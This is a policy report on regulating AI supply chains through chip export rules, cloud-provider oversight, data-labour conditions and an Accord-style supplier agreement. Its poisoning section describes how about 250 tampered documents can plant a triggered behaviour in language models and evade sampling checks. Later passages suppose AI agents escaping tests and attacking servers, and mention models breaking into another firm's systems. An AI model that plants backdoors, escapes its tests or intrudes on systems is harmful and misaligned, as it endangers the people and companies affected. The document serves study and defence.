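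Exports of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever the chips are for, because BIS thinks smugglers are especially likely to divert chips from these countries. BIS can add other countries. A recipient with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States is exempt, but the exporter must send BIS a monthly report of the companies involved, the products, their total processing performance (TPP), the quantities and the dates. An Amazon data centre in Malaysia can therefore get its chips without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. BIS will take into account how well each country enforces its own export controls.

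The biggest gap is inside the United States. The rule covers exports and transfers in foreign countries, and National Law Review concludes that it does not apply to computing power rented from an American data centre. A Chinese developer that loses its capacity in Osaka might therefore find a replacement in Virginia. The unfinished identification rule would have required the American provider to check who the developer was. American providers can refuse such business, and many probably would.

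### Does BIS have the authority?

Before it reversed its position, BIS advised companies that providers of computing capacity were outside the export regulations because they send users no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another law firm's analysis, calls the November rule a significant exception to that advice and raises doubts about whether the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 supports all of it.

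BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access through the cloud. Congress has not passed the bill. The agency's support for it gives critics a fair reason to doubt that BIS already had this power.

The agency's best answer is that it has long controlled what people do with exported goods. An exporter can need a licence for an ordinary machine tool if it knows the tool will go into a weapons programme. On this view, a data centre that rents chips to a Chinese company has put them to a restricted use. The argument works well when a seller knows about the plan before shipping. It is more strained when an operator bought its chips lawfully years ago and now takes on a new customer, because BIS then has to describe a remote login as a transfer of hardware.

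The duty to license existing services looks the weakest. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify the prohibition those licences would lift, or define the "significant" volume of computing power that requires one, although BIS seems to have the 12,000,000 threshold in mind.

A company would have a hard time testing this in court. The 2018 Act exempts export controls from most of the ordinary law under which American judges review agencies' decisions, so the company would probably have to show that BIS had exceeded its powers under the Act. Most operators also need BIS's goodwill to get their next shipment. The rule is already in force, and violations carry the Act's civil and criminal penalties, but BIS is taking comments until mid-January 2027 and may change it.

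If its legal basis is doubtful, the rule is a weak legal precedent for safety regulation, but it is still a useful practical one. It relies on data centres around the world being able to identify their large customers, trace who owns those customers and measure their use. A regulator with clear authority from Congress could ask for the same information about dangerous models.

### How banking regulators reach cloud companies

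Banks keep accounts and process payments on rented servers, so financial regulators had to deal with cloud companies before AI regulators did, and they started with the contracts between banks and providers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets terms that a bank's contract must include when a cloud provider supports a critical function. The bank, its auditors and its regulator must have the right to inspect the provider, including on site, and to copy relevant documents. The contract must also state where the provider will keep data, require the provider to help after an incident, and give the bank time to move its systems if it leaves.

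The regulator enforces these terms against the bank, which it already supervises. The bank must get the provider to agree to them, much as the Accord reached factories through the brands. A small bank alone has little power over Amazon, but Amazon would struggle to refuse terms that every bank in the EU needs.

Audit rights are hard to use effectively. Two auditors from a regional bank would learn little from visiting an Amazon data centre, and hundreds of banks would ask the same questions. EU rules let banks share audits, and DORA also puts the most important technology suppliers under direct supervision.

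The EU's authorities for banking, securities and insurance choose which suppliers to supervise. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. For each company, one of the three authorities leads the supervision and can demand documents, question staff, inspect premises and recommend changes.

If a company withholds information or blocks an inspection, the lead authority can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for every day that it refuses, for at most six months. The most it could pay is therefore:

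1% × *annual turnover* × 182 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.5% of *annual turnover*

A company with a turnover of €200 billion would face fines of up to €5.5 million a day and about €1 billion in total. A company cannot be fined this way for rejecting a recommendation, but it has to explain its reasons, and the authority can make the refusal public. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to suspend or stop using the service.

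That last step resembles the Accord's threat to withdraw orders, but it is not very believable. A brand can move a shirt order to another factory within a season, while a bank may need years to leave a cloud provider, and rushing the move could cause the outage that regulators want to avoid. Supervisors' everyday access to documents and staff probably matters more. It is unclear whether the supervisors had fined any company by late 2026.

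The UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties", whose rules took effect in January 2025. The Treasury can designate a company if its failure could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the financial system. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority can then make the company report serious incidents, test its ability to recover and provide information. They can also order expert reviews and give it directions. They can punish breaches with public censure or restrictions on its services to financial firms, rather than with fines.

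The regulators can use these powers only on companies the Treasury has designated, and a year after the rules took effect, it had designated none. An Amazon outage disrupted several British banks in October 2025, and in January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the government to start designating companies. It is unclear whether the Treasury has designated any since.

Both regimes exist to keep financial services running. An inspector from the EU's banking authority would check whether payments could survive a fire or a cyberattack, but would have no reason to ask what an AI developer is training in the same building. Some of the resulting security work would incidentally protect developers' models from theft.

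The contract method would need to change to work for AI. A bank needs a licence to operate, so its regulator can use its power over the bank to impose terms on the cloud provider. The intermediary proposal would instead use the provider to oversee the customer, which may have no regulator at all. An American developer needs no licence to train a model. Congress could require developers to accept audit and access clauses in their cloud contracts, or put the duty directly on large cloud providers, as DORA does.

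A cloud provider's duty to keep services running can also clash with a duty to cut off a dangerous customer. If a bank relies on a developer's model, suspending the developer's cloud access could disrupt the bank's services. A regulator could reduce the disruption by ordering the provider to stop a new training run but keep released models online, unless a released model is the danger.

### Privacy, cost and ways around the rules

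The privacy objection to know-your-customer checks is fairly weak for very large customers. A provider already has their names, their payment details and a record of the chip-hours they use. A regulator would learn about a few companies that spend millions on computing power, and hardly anything about ordinary users. The objection is much stronger if the provider, which may compete with the customer, has to look at the customer's code or data.

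The November rule creates a different confidentiality problem because it sends customer information to the chip seller. Nvidia could learn a good deal about the customers who rent its chips from a neocloud, and its Fleet Intelligence tool shows it where the chips are. Data centres could instead send customer names straight to BIS and give the seller only a confirmation, but BIS would need enough staff to read what it received.

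The cost of compliance depends heavily on the threshold. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, renting 758 H100s for a year costs about $16.6 million, so even a $20,000 investigation of the customer's ownership would add little more than 0.1%. Heim and colleagues expected only a limited effect on competition because they were considering workloads that cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. The November threshold is at the bottom of that range. A neocloud also has to screen customers below the threshold to find out whether several belong to the same group, and a small neocloud may have no compliance department to do this.

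Heim and colleagues worry more about customers moving abroad. Customers could easily escape a safety duty that applied only to American cloud companies, since a foreign provider could offer the same Nvidia chips without the same checks. BIS avoids much of this problem by attaching its duties to the chips, so they still apply if a data centre moves from Malaysia to Japan. It has also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion. But a customer could switch to Huawei chips, which the duties don't cover if they contain no controlled American technology.

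Many of the largest developers own their data centres, so they would not have to move to avoid rules on cloud providers. Google and Meta train models on their own chips, so no outside provider can keep records on them or cut them off. Heim and colleagues would give such a company the same duties towards its AI division that a cloud provider has towards a customer. This would stop a developer from avoiding the rules by calling its use internal. But it would also leave one part of Google checking another, and self-inspection has a poor record in the clothing industry.

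A regulator could compare a company's reports with another company's records. If Nvidia had sold Meta 100,000 chips and Meta reported work on only 60,000, the regulator would know to ask about the other 40,000. Google designs many of its own chips, so the closest independent record might be delivery figures from the manufacturer, such as TSMC.

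## What binds the suppliers of training data?

A developer that rents chips has a contract with a cloud provider, but much of the text it trains on comes from people who never agreed to supply anything. Common Crawl, a non-profit, copies billions of web pages and lets anyone download them for free, so a developer that uses the archive has no purchase contract that could include a safety clause.

Companies that pay people to label or check data are easier to bind because they have customers, staff and often offices. Labour law and data-protection law already apply to them. However, their customers can move the work to another country within days.

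### From web crawls to labelling offices

Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training dataset, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). Licensors such as Reddit control their material and charge for it, so a buyer can at least negotiate terms with them.

Labelling firms mostly sell labour. Their workers tag objects in photographs, rate a chatbot's answers or pick out violent text. Many of these firms also employ content moderators, who decide whether social media posts break a platform's rules. Moderators belong in this supply chain because platforms use their decisions to train automatic filters.

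The buyers include most of the big AI companies. Scale AI labels data for OpenAI, Google and others, and has also worked for Anthropic and the US government, according to *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026). Sama, a San Francisco company with operations in Kenya, has served Meta and Microsoft. Teleperformance, based in Paris, moderates content for TikTok and Meta.

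*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 firms that do this work in Africa alone. Ten had active operations on the continent, spread over 43 countries. The map is useful for showing where the firms are, but its staff numbers are unreliable, with one outsourcing company listed as having more than three million employees.

A buyer may be several contracts away from the person doing the work. *Where does AI come from?* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) describes a French worker who checked whether an American company's voice assistant had understood its users. The company used a Chinese platform, which advertised the job on a Japanese website. A Spanish subcontractor handled recruitment, and an Italian one managed the daily work.

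Tubaro and colleagues studied data work between 2018 and 2022, mainly in France, Madagascar and Venezuela. They collected 908 questionnaires in France, 294 in Madagascar and 2,428 from Spain and Latin America, and interviewed workers and managers. They found two main ways of organising the work, and many mixtures of the two.

| | Online marketplace | Outsourcing firm |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's position | Self-employed, usually at home | Employee, often in an office |
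| Typical work | Producing and labelling data in bulk | Checking a product's output, confidential work |
| Example | Venezuelans who earned $3–5 for a set of selfies to train face recognition | Workers in Madagascar who watched French shop cameras for thieves, a job that customers thought software was doing |
| Main weakness | Pay by the task and no job security | Short contracts with a firm that has little money |

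The employees had steadier pay and could learn from colleagues. But their employer was a small local company under pressure from foreign clients, and they had no claim on the clients' profits. Laws that turn self-employed platform workers into employees would therefore solve only part of the problem. Tubaro and colleagues recommend combining them with laws that make the buyer responsible for conditions throughout its supply chain.

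### Pay, stress and short contracts

Pidoux and colleagues wrote their survey with the African Content Moderators Union, which sent it to workers through its network. They received 81 responses. Respondents could skip questions, so the number of answers varies by question.

| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Earned $500 a month or less | 47 of 58 |
| Worked more than eight hours a day | 38 of 62 |
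| Had a contract for more than eight hours a day | 27 of 61 |
| Had a contract of less than three months | 15 of 63 |
| Had no contract | 7 of 63 |
| Suffered high emotional stress | 54 of 63 |
| Lacked psychological support | 47 of 63 |
| Feared reprisals for speaking up | 52 of 63 |

(The pay figure is the sum of the relevant salary brackets in the survey. The paper gives 42, apparently because it left out the five people who earned under $100.) Average earnings in Kenya were $590 a month.

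These percentages probably don't apply to the whole industry. A union found the respondents, 67 of the 81 were out of work when they answered, and 48 of the 68 who named an employer had worked for Sama. People with a grievance against a former employer are more likely to fill in a survey like this. Only three respondents had worked purely as labellers, so the survey is mostly evidence about moderation. It is good evidence that these problems occur at more than one company, but much weaker evidence of how common they are.

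In December 2024, lawyers for former Facebook moderators in Kenya filed medical reports in which a psychiatrist had diagnosed more than 140 of them with post-traumatic stress disorder. All of them were suing, so their rate of illness can't be generalized to all moderators, but 140 cases is a lot for one contractor's staff.

Public criticism has improved conditions somewhat, but not reliably. Fairwork, a research project that scores employers on pay, contracts and management, first found that Sama met none of its standards. Sama then made 24 policy changes and scored five out of ten in 2023. By the 2024/2025 assessment its score had dropped to three, as Tighanimine and colleagues recount. Fairwork's standards are not legally binding, so nobody could sue Sama over the drop.

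### Contracts recovered under European law

Some workers had never received a copy of the contract they signed. Tighanimine and colleagues helped five of them get their documents through the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people demand a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. Three had worked for Teleperformance and two for Sama. Both companies have offices in the EU, so the researchers argued that the law also protected these workers in Africa.

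The company normally has one month to reply. The workers first asked whether it held data about them, then listed the records they wanted, and sent up to three reminders. The process lasted from November 2024 to March 2025. Teleperformance made them use an online form that couldn't handle two kinds of request at once, and sent one worker a broken link.

Four of the five workers eventually received a contract or appointment letter. Teleperformance paid two workers 30,000 and 36,000 Kenyan shillings a month, or roughly $230 and $280. Teleperformance and Sama both offered bonuses of up to 20% for reaching targets that the contracts didn't specify. One Sama worker's contract was renewed twice for a year, then for one week, then for three months.

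The job descriptions were misleading. Teleperformance had hired one moderator as a "customer service representative". The only description of duties that Sama provided did not use the words "content moderation" or warn about traumatic material. A worker can hardly consent to a psychological risk when her employer has misdescribed the job.

Sama's two confidentiality agreements covered information about employees and almost anything about the company's operations. They lasted five years after the worker left and allowed Sama to seek a court order against anyone who broke them. A worker who told a union organiser about her hours could therefore fear a lawsuit, even if a court would not enforce the agreements.

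The five people had already spoken publicly about their jobs, so they are not a representative sample, and the researchers don't claim they are. But the evidence comes from the companies' own documents, so it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. The method is also cheap enough for a union to repeat. Its legal basis is less certain for a firm with no European office. Both companies answered the requests, so the workers did not need a ruling on how far the law reaches.

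### Illegal images, private documents and leaks

Labelling staff are harmed by what they see, but a dataset can also harm people who never worked on it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train image generators, contained links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. The Observatory found them by comparing digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse material, since opening the files could be a crime. This method works well only for images that the police already know about. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in 2024.

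Personal data is far more common. In 2025, researchers checked 0.1% of CommonPool, another large image dataset, and found thousands of identity documents and recognisable faces. They estimated from this sample that the whole dataset contained hundreds of millions of images with personal information.

A labelling firm can also leak what its customers give it. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI had kept documents about confidential projects for Meta, Google and xAI in online files that anyone with the link could open. One contractor's carelessness can thus expose several competing developers. Each subcontractor adds to the risk, and the developer may not know all of them.

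### A few hundred documents among billions

People can also corrupt training data on purpose, which researchers call data poisoning. An attacker may want to make a model worse in general, or to plant a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. In earlier experiments, researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control some percentage of the data, which would make the largest datasets the hardest to corrupt.

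In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported otherwise in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. About 250 tampered documents were enough to plant a simple behaviour at every size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The tampered documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

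The behaviour was deliberately low-stakes. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the same holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. Still, if the number needed stays roughly constant, inspection by sampling becomes almost useless. For a dataset of *N* documents with *k* tampered ones, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes at least one is about:

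*P* = 1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)ⁿ

Suppose someone has tampered with 250 documents in a dataset of one billion. An inspector who reads 10,000 has a 0.25% chance of coming across one. To have an even chance, she would need to read about 2.8 million, which at two minutes each would take 46 working years. She would also have to recognise the document, which might look like an ordinary web page. If the dataset were ten times larger and still contained 250 such documents, she would need to read ten times as many to have the same chance.

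Quality clauses in labelling contracts have a similar weakness. A buyer that accepts 99% accuracy in a batch of 100,000 items allows 1,000 errors, and 250 deliberate ones could go unnoticed among them. The 2025 experiments showed the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage of training that uses smaller, more carefully chosen datasets. Labelling firms often supply this data, but a fine-tuning set may be small enough for the buyer to check every item, which is impossible for a web crawl.

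Later work by Graf and colleagues qualifies the finding. They tested whether text planted on public web pages would get through the filters that developers normally use, simulating the process to avoid contaminating real sites, and found that some of it would. Training the models afterwards to follow instructions weakened the planted text's effect, and larger models retained less of it than smaller ones. Ordinary later training may therefore provide some protection, but a developer would be unwise to rely on it.

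Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, looked at general quality instead of hidden behaviours. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether part of the data was corrupted, and compared how well each predicted clean text. The loss of quality roughly followed:

*loss of quality* = *C* × (*share of bad data*)ᵃ

Both *C* and *a* changed with model size and training progress. A limit on the percentage of bad data is therefore a sensible way to protect general quality. Halder and colleagues did not test planted behaviours. For those, the 2025 results suggest that the number of documents matters more than the percentage.

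Defenders do have one advantage, as Anthropic points out, because an attacker has to plant the documents before the developer inspects the dataset and tests the finished model. The developer can therefore adapt after the attacker no longer can. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) recommend filters and auditable records of what data a developer used and where it came from. Records would not reveal a tampered page by themselves, but a developer that discovered one could use them to trace its source and look for others. An auditor could also check whether a supplier had kept the records, so a duty to keep them would be much easier to enforce than a promise that a billion documents are clean.

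### Disclosure laws in Europe and California

The law already restricts some training data. Possessing child abuse images is a crime almost everywhere, and the GDPR requires a legal basis for collecting personal data, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. Regulators can enforce these rules only if they know what is in a dataset, and two newer laws make developers disclose some of that information.

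Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template asks for:

- the main public datasets, and general information about licensed data
- the most heavily used web domains, normally the top 10% by the amount of content taken
- any use of customers' data or of data that other AI models produced
- the steps taken to respect copyright and remove illegal material

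The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and older ones must comply by August 2027. The Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI that Californians can use to post a summary of their training datasets. The summary must include the sources or owners, the rough number of items, and whether the data includes personal information or copyrighted work. The law has no penalty of its own, so enforcement would probably depend on California's general law against unfair business practices. xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing among other things that it would expose trade secrets.

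Both laws are mainly useful to people checking whether a developer used their work. A few hundred tampered pages on obscure websites would fall outside the top 10% of domains. Neither law requires the developer to disclose who labelled the data, what they earned or how many subcontractors stood between them and the developer. Both laws bind only the developer, so a data supplier that gives the developer false information is at most in breach of contract.

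### Laws that make the buyer responsible

Due-diligence laws come closer to what the Accord did, because they require large companies to look for abuses among their suppliers and act on them. *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain* (Johnston, 2025) examines which of these laws apply to AI companies, and the table uses its analysis for Germany, Norway and California. The EU entry reflects the amendments of early 2026, which greatly reduced the number of companies covered.

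| Law | Who must comply | Does it reach data work? |
|---|---|---|
| EU due-diligence directive | EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover; foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion in turnover inside the EU | Yes, because it covers services, but not until July 2029 |
| Germany's Supply Chain Act | Companies with at least 1,000 employees in Germany | Yes for Google and Microsoft, but not for OpenAI or Anthropic in 2025 |
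| Norway's Transparency Act | Larger companies with a taxable presence in Norway | Yes for Google and Microsoft, but not for OpenAI or Anthropic in 2025 |
| California's supply-chain law | Retailers and manufacturers with worldwide receipts above $100 million | No, because it covers only physical goods |

The largest American developers would probably still fall under the EU directive. OpenAI's revenue was running at $10 billion a year in June 2025, and has grown since. Even at that rate, earning about 17% of it from EU customers would have brought the company under the directive. The amendments also capped fines at 3% of worldwide turnover and removed the EU-wide right to sue over a breach, so victims must rely on each country's own law. Johnston's fairly hopeful view of the directive predates these changes and now looks too generous.

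Germany's employee thresholds seem badly suited to AI. A developer can earn billions with a few thousand staff, most of them in California, while thousands more people work on its data through contractors and don't count toward the threshold. Johnston suggests thresholds based on turnover or the number of users. Under Norway's law, anyone can write to a covered company and ask how it deals with abuses in its supply chain, and the company has to answer. Workers could use this right now.

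American trade law does little to bind data suppliers. Its ban on importing products made with forced labour, including the special rule for Xinjiang, covers only goods. A labelled dataset arrives over the internet as a service, so customs officers cannot stop it as they would a container of shirts.

### What moderators' unions have won

UNI Global Union, one of the two international federations that signed the Accord in 2013, has also been organising in this industry. In December 2022 it signed a global agreement with Teleperformance, in which the company promised to respect its workers' right to form unions. In April 2025 moderators' unions from several countries, including Kenya, Ghana and Turkey, met in Nairobi and founded the Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators with UNI's support. The alliance wants limits on daily exposure to traumatic material, an end to unrealistic quotas,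 and counselling that continues after the job ends.

So far the alliance has organised and drawn up a list of demands, but no major platform or AI developer appears to have signed a binding agreement with it. The Teleperformance agreement binds a supplier, but Meta and TikTok did not sign it, so they can set a price or a quota that makes it hard for Teleperformance to keep its promises.

Workers have had more success in court. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by American moderators, most of whom worked for contractors. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that Kenyan judges could hear former moderators' claims against Meta, although Sama had employed them. This weakens OpenAI's 2023 defence that a subcontractor managed its Kenyan workers. But the ruling decided only that Meta could be sued in Kenya, and it is unclear whether the moderators there have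 received any compensation.

Organisers have also lost their jobs. All five workers who co-wrote the African survey had lost or left theirs, and the union's members believe that their dismissals were retaliation. Two of the five lost their jobs at the same time, when Sama's project moved to a rival shortly before their contracts ran out.

### Would a buyers' agreement work?

As in the clothing trade, a few rich buyers deal with many weaker suppliers, and a labelling firm that raises wages alone may lose its contracts to one that doesn't. If the main buyers all accepted the same standard, no labelling firm could undercut the others by ignoring it.

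The cost would be small for companies of this size. Raising the pay of 10,000 workers from $300 a month to the Kenyan average of $590 would cost $34.8 million a year, about half the estimated value of Reddit's agreement with OpenAI. Counselling and shorter shifts would add to the cost, but a developer could not plausibly call them unaffordable.

The bigger problem is that buyers can move the work elsewhere. A clothing brand needs time to find another factory and check its samples, whereas a labelling project needs little more than computers and people who speak the right language. Tighanimine and colleagues note that Scale AI stopped operating in Kenya and Nigeria without warning or paying its workers. An agreement that covered only Kenya, as the Accord covered only Bangladesh, would give buyers a reason to leave.

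The duties would therefore have to follow the buyer's work to any country. If Meta signed and then moved a project from Nairobi to Accra, the same rules would apply in Accra. That removes the incentive to leave, but it doesn't help the workers left behind in Nairobi. Notice pay would fit better than the Accord's promise to keep orders steady for two years, which would make little sense for a project that lasts six weeks. For 1,000 workers on $300 a month, three months' notice pay would cost the buyer $900,000, which is enough to discourage a sudden exit without making it impossible to end a project.

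The buyer would also have to disclose every subcontractor to inspectors. The Accord struggled with factories that brands didn't know they were using, and a chain like the one behind the French worker's voice assistant would be harder to trace. Confidentiality agreements would need an exception for complaints and union business. Without it, workers who expect a lawsuit would rarely report abuse, and an agreement like the one in Dindigul relies on those reports.

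Such an agreement would be easiest to apply in outsourcing firms. In the African survey, 37 of 67 workers had worked only on site, so an inspector could visit their workplaces and interview them. A Venezuelan who labels images at home through a marketplace has no workplace to inspect, and may not know which company the work is for. For her, a minimum rate per task and a right to appeal against being shut out of the marketplace would matter more than an inspection.

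AI developers have less reason to sign an agreement than clothing brands had in 2013. The brands' customers had seen photographs of Rana Plaza, while the harm to data workers mostly happens out of sight and to one person at a time. Developers can also use AI models for some of the labelling, which weakens any threat to withhold labour. The unions' best leverage may be the developers' interest in good data, since a tired worker with a quota and a one-week contract is unlikely to check it carefully.

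## Who could sign and enforce a binding agreement for AI suppliers?

A few hundred clothing brands gained power over their factories by threatening to leave together. *Amidst the trend towards mandatory due diligence, the Bangladesh Accord model should not be abandoned* (Wilde-Ramsing, 2021) called this "collective leverage". In the market for AI chips, the few powerful companies are the sellers. While customers are queuing for Nvidia's chips, one buyer's departure mostly helps the next customer in the queue.

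### How scarcity changes the leverage

A chip designer loses money on a departing buyer only if it can't sell the chips to someone else:

*cost of losing a buyer* = *chips left unsold* × *profit per chip*

Suppose a chip designer sells 100,000 chips a year to each of four large buyers, and other customers would buy another 150,000 at the same price. If one large buyer leaves, the other customers buy its share and the designer loses nothing. If all four leave, 250,000 chips go unsold, and at an assumed profit of $20,000 per chip the designer loses $5 billion a year.

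Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft provide about 45% of Nvidia's revenue, so they could hurt it if they all stopped buying its chips. But each would be tempted to keep buying and take the chips that the others gave up. A developer that gives up its chips could fall behind its competitors, whereas a clothing brand that leaves a factory in Dhaka has to find another supplier.

Refusing to supply a customer costs a seller less when chips are scarce, because other buyers will take them. If Nvidia refuses to sell 10,000 chips to a careless neocloud, the neocloud could lose its whole business. On the same assumption, Nvidia loses $200 million in profit if the chips go unsold, $15 million if the next customer wants $1,500 off each chip, and nothing if that customer pays full price.

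This advantage lasts only as long as the shortage. In a glut, Nvidia would need every customer, including the careless ones. Refusing to sell a customer new chips also doesn't affect the chips it already has, and the threat of refusal has little force against Google, which designs its own.

| Market | Who can make the strongest threat | When the threat is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Brands acting together | The factory can find other buyers |
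| AI chips | Chip designers, over neoclouds and small developers | Chips are plentiful, or the customer designs its own |
| Cloud capacity | Large providers, over small developers | One customer brings in billions, or owns its data centres |
| Data labelling | Developers acting together | Developers don't know who their subcontractors are |

Lenders could treat a neocloud's safety breach as a default on its loan, as Katten suggested for export breaches. But a lender mainly wants repayment, so it would probably overlook a breach that didn't threaten the borrower's income.

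Insurers can raise premiums or refuse cover, but they pay only up to the policy limit. An insurer with a $500 million limit would bear 1% of the loss from a $50 billion disaster, so it would spend less on prevention than the full loss would justify.

Governments have the strongest means of enforcement because they can withhold export licences, subsidies and public contracts. But their policies can change after an election, as when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

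### Three possible agreements

An agreement could use these kinds of leverage in three ways.

| | Suppliers bind their customers | Developers bind their suppliers | Suppliers sign with an independent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Chip designers or cloud providers, and each customer | AI developers and data workers' unions | Chip designers, cloud providers and a safety council |
| Main duties | Customers show where chips are and who uses them | Developers make labelling firms protect workers and data | Suppliers report large customers and stop supplying dangerous ones |
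| Who can bring a claim | The supplier | The unions | The council |
| Forum | A court or commercial arbitration | International arbitration | International arbitration |
| Remedy | Suspension of deliveries or service | Payment for improvements, then loss of orders | An order to stop supplying, and loss of the profit |
| Funding | The supplier, through its prices | Developers, by how much data work they buy | A levy on each chip |

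Suppliers could bind their customers fastest, since they already have contracts with them. But only the supplier could enforce the terms, as with Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement.

An agreement between developers and unions would suit data labelling, where it could closely follow the Accord, but it would have little effect on Nvidia. Developers might still get cloud providers to accept a common security standard, because the theft of one developer's model from a provider would alarm other developers.

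For chips and cloud capacity, the agreement with an independent council is the strongest, because someone with no stake in the sale could take the supplier to arbitration. But suppliers have little commercial reason to sign it. The brands signed the Accord only after Rana Plaza collapsed. Weeks before the Accord was due to expire in 2021, Wilde-Ramsing noted that no company had publicly backed keeping it legally binding.

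The brands eventually signed again, and 300 had joined the successor agreement by September 2026, according to International Accord. For AI suppliers, a government could provide the missing incentive by offering signatories faster export licences. The successor agreement has one framework with separate addenda for Bangladesh and Pakistan. An AI agreement could copy this structure, with one addendum for chips and cloud capacity and another, between developers and unions, for data work.

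### The core clauses

The main terms for chips and cloud capacity might read as follows, with numbers that are only starting points:

1. A supplier reports every sale or rental of more than 1,000 advanced AI chips to the council's chief inspector within 14 days. This applies in every country, including the United States.
2. The inspector adds up the reports from all suppliers. A corporate group with more than 10,000 chips becomes a "covered customer".
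3. A supplier's contract with a covered customer requires it to admit inspectors, repair hazards by set deadlines and impose the same terms on anyone who rents its chips.
4. Only the inspector can find a serious breach, using a written list of grounds. The customer has ten days to respond first, unless waiting would put lives at risk.
5. Within seven days of a finding, every supplier stops new deliveries and new rentals to that customer. Existing services continue unless the inspector orders otherwise.
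6. The council can bring a claim against a supplier that doesn't comply. A joint committee has 21 days to settle it, and a tied vote or no answer sends it to arbitration.
7. The agreement names the place of arbitration, the rules and who appoints the arbitrators. They can order the supplier to stop, hand over its profit from the forbidden sale and pay the council's costs.
8. Chip designers pay $10 for each advanced chip they sell or install in their own data centres. Part of the money goes into a fund for legal claims.

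The tied-vote clause and the named rules would avoid the kind of procedural arguments that delayed the two Accord arbitrations. The unions relied on free lawyers in those cases, but a separate legal fund would mean the council didn't have to. If signatories sold or installed a million chips a year, the levy would raise $10 million. It would add about 0.03% to the price of a chip, assuming a price of $30,000.

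The list of grounds would be the hardest part to write. It might include refusing an inspection, failing to fix a known way to steal a model, and continuing tests after an AI system had escaped from them. A ground such as "building dangerous AI" would be far too vague.

### One breach from finding to award

Suppose AI agents belonging to an invented developer, Alder, escape from a test and attack another company's servers. The inspector gives Alder 30 days to isolate its test network, but Alder keeps testing without isolating it. On 1 March, after hearing Alder's explanation, the inspector rules that Alder has committed a serious breach. Every supplier has until 8 March to stop new deliveries to Alder.

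On 20 March a chip designer delivers 5,000 chips to Alder, arguing that the order came before the finding. The council complains on 25 March. The committee splits evenly and the 21 days end on 15 April, so the case goes to arbitration. The arbitrators order the designer to stop deliveries while they hear the case.

A year later they rule that clause 5 covers deliveries, whatever the date of the order. The designer made a profit of $20,000 per chip, so it must hand over $100 million and pay the council's costs. If it refuses, the council can ask a court to enforce the award. More than 170 countries have joined the 1958 New York Convention, which requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards with limited exceptions.

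Alder still has the 5,000 chips. If it had rented them, the inspector could have ordered the cloud provider to switch them off, which is a good reason for the agreement to cover both chip and cloud suppliers.

The payment is also a weak deterrent, because a designer that breaks the rule and escapes notice keeps its profit. To remove the incentive, the payment would have to be:

*payment* = *profit from the breach* ÷ *chance of being caught*

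If the council catches half of all breaches, the designer should pay $200 million. American courts often refuse to enforce a contract penalty well above the loss it is meant to cover, so a payment that large would probably need a statute and a regulator.

### Who stands in for the unions?

The unions that enforced the Accord had members who worked in the unsafe buildings, whereas the victims of a misused AI model could be anyone, and most have never heard of the company that supplied the chips.

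If a reckless customer creates a 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster, with the loss spread over 100 million people, the expected loss is $100 million in total but only $1 per person. Nobody would spend $2 million on arbitration to avoid losing $1, so the agreement has to give someone the right and the money to act for everyone at risk.

Data workers' unions are the natural parties to bring claims about data work, and they have taken steps towards organising across borders. But they have no special knowledge of chip sales or dangerous training runs.

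Engineers often know about such things, but they are better placed to be witnesses than claimants. Many own shares in their employer, and few belong to a union. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, was resigning when he publicly warned about the dangers of AI in September 2026. An agreement could protect and reward engineers who report a breach without leaving them to run the case.

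Insurers would sue only if a breach threatened to cost them money. Companies that an AI system could attack, such as hospitals and electricity networks, have more to lose. Hugging Face, for example, suffered direct losses after OpenAI's models broke into its systems, and would have been motivated to sue. But if such companies could sue only after they had been harmed, they could not prevent the harm.

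A public-interest body could act earlier, because an arbitration agreement can give anyone its parties choose the right to bring a claim, whereas American federal courts normally hear only claimants who have suffered a concrete injury or are about to. But such a body may be less accountable than a union. A union leader who neglects unsafe factories may lose the next election, while a charity's directors answer mostly to its donors, who may include investors in AI companies.

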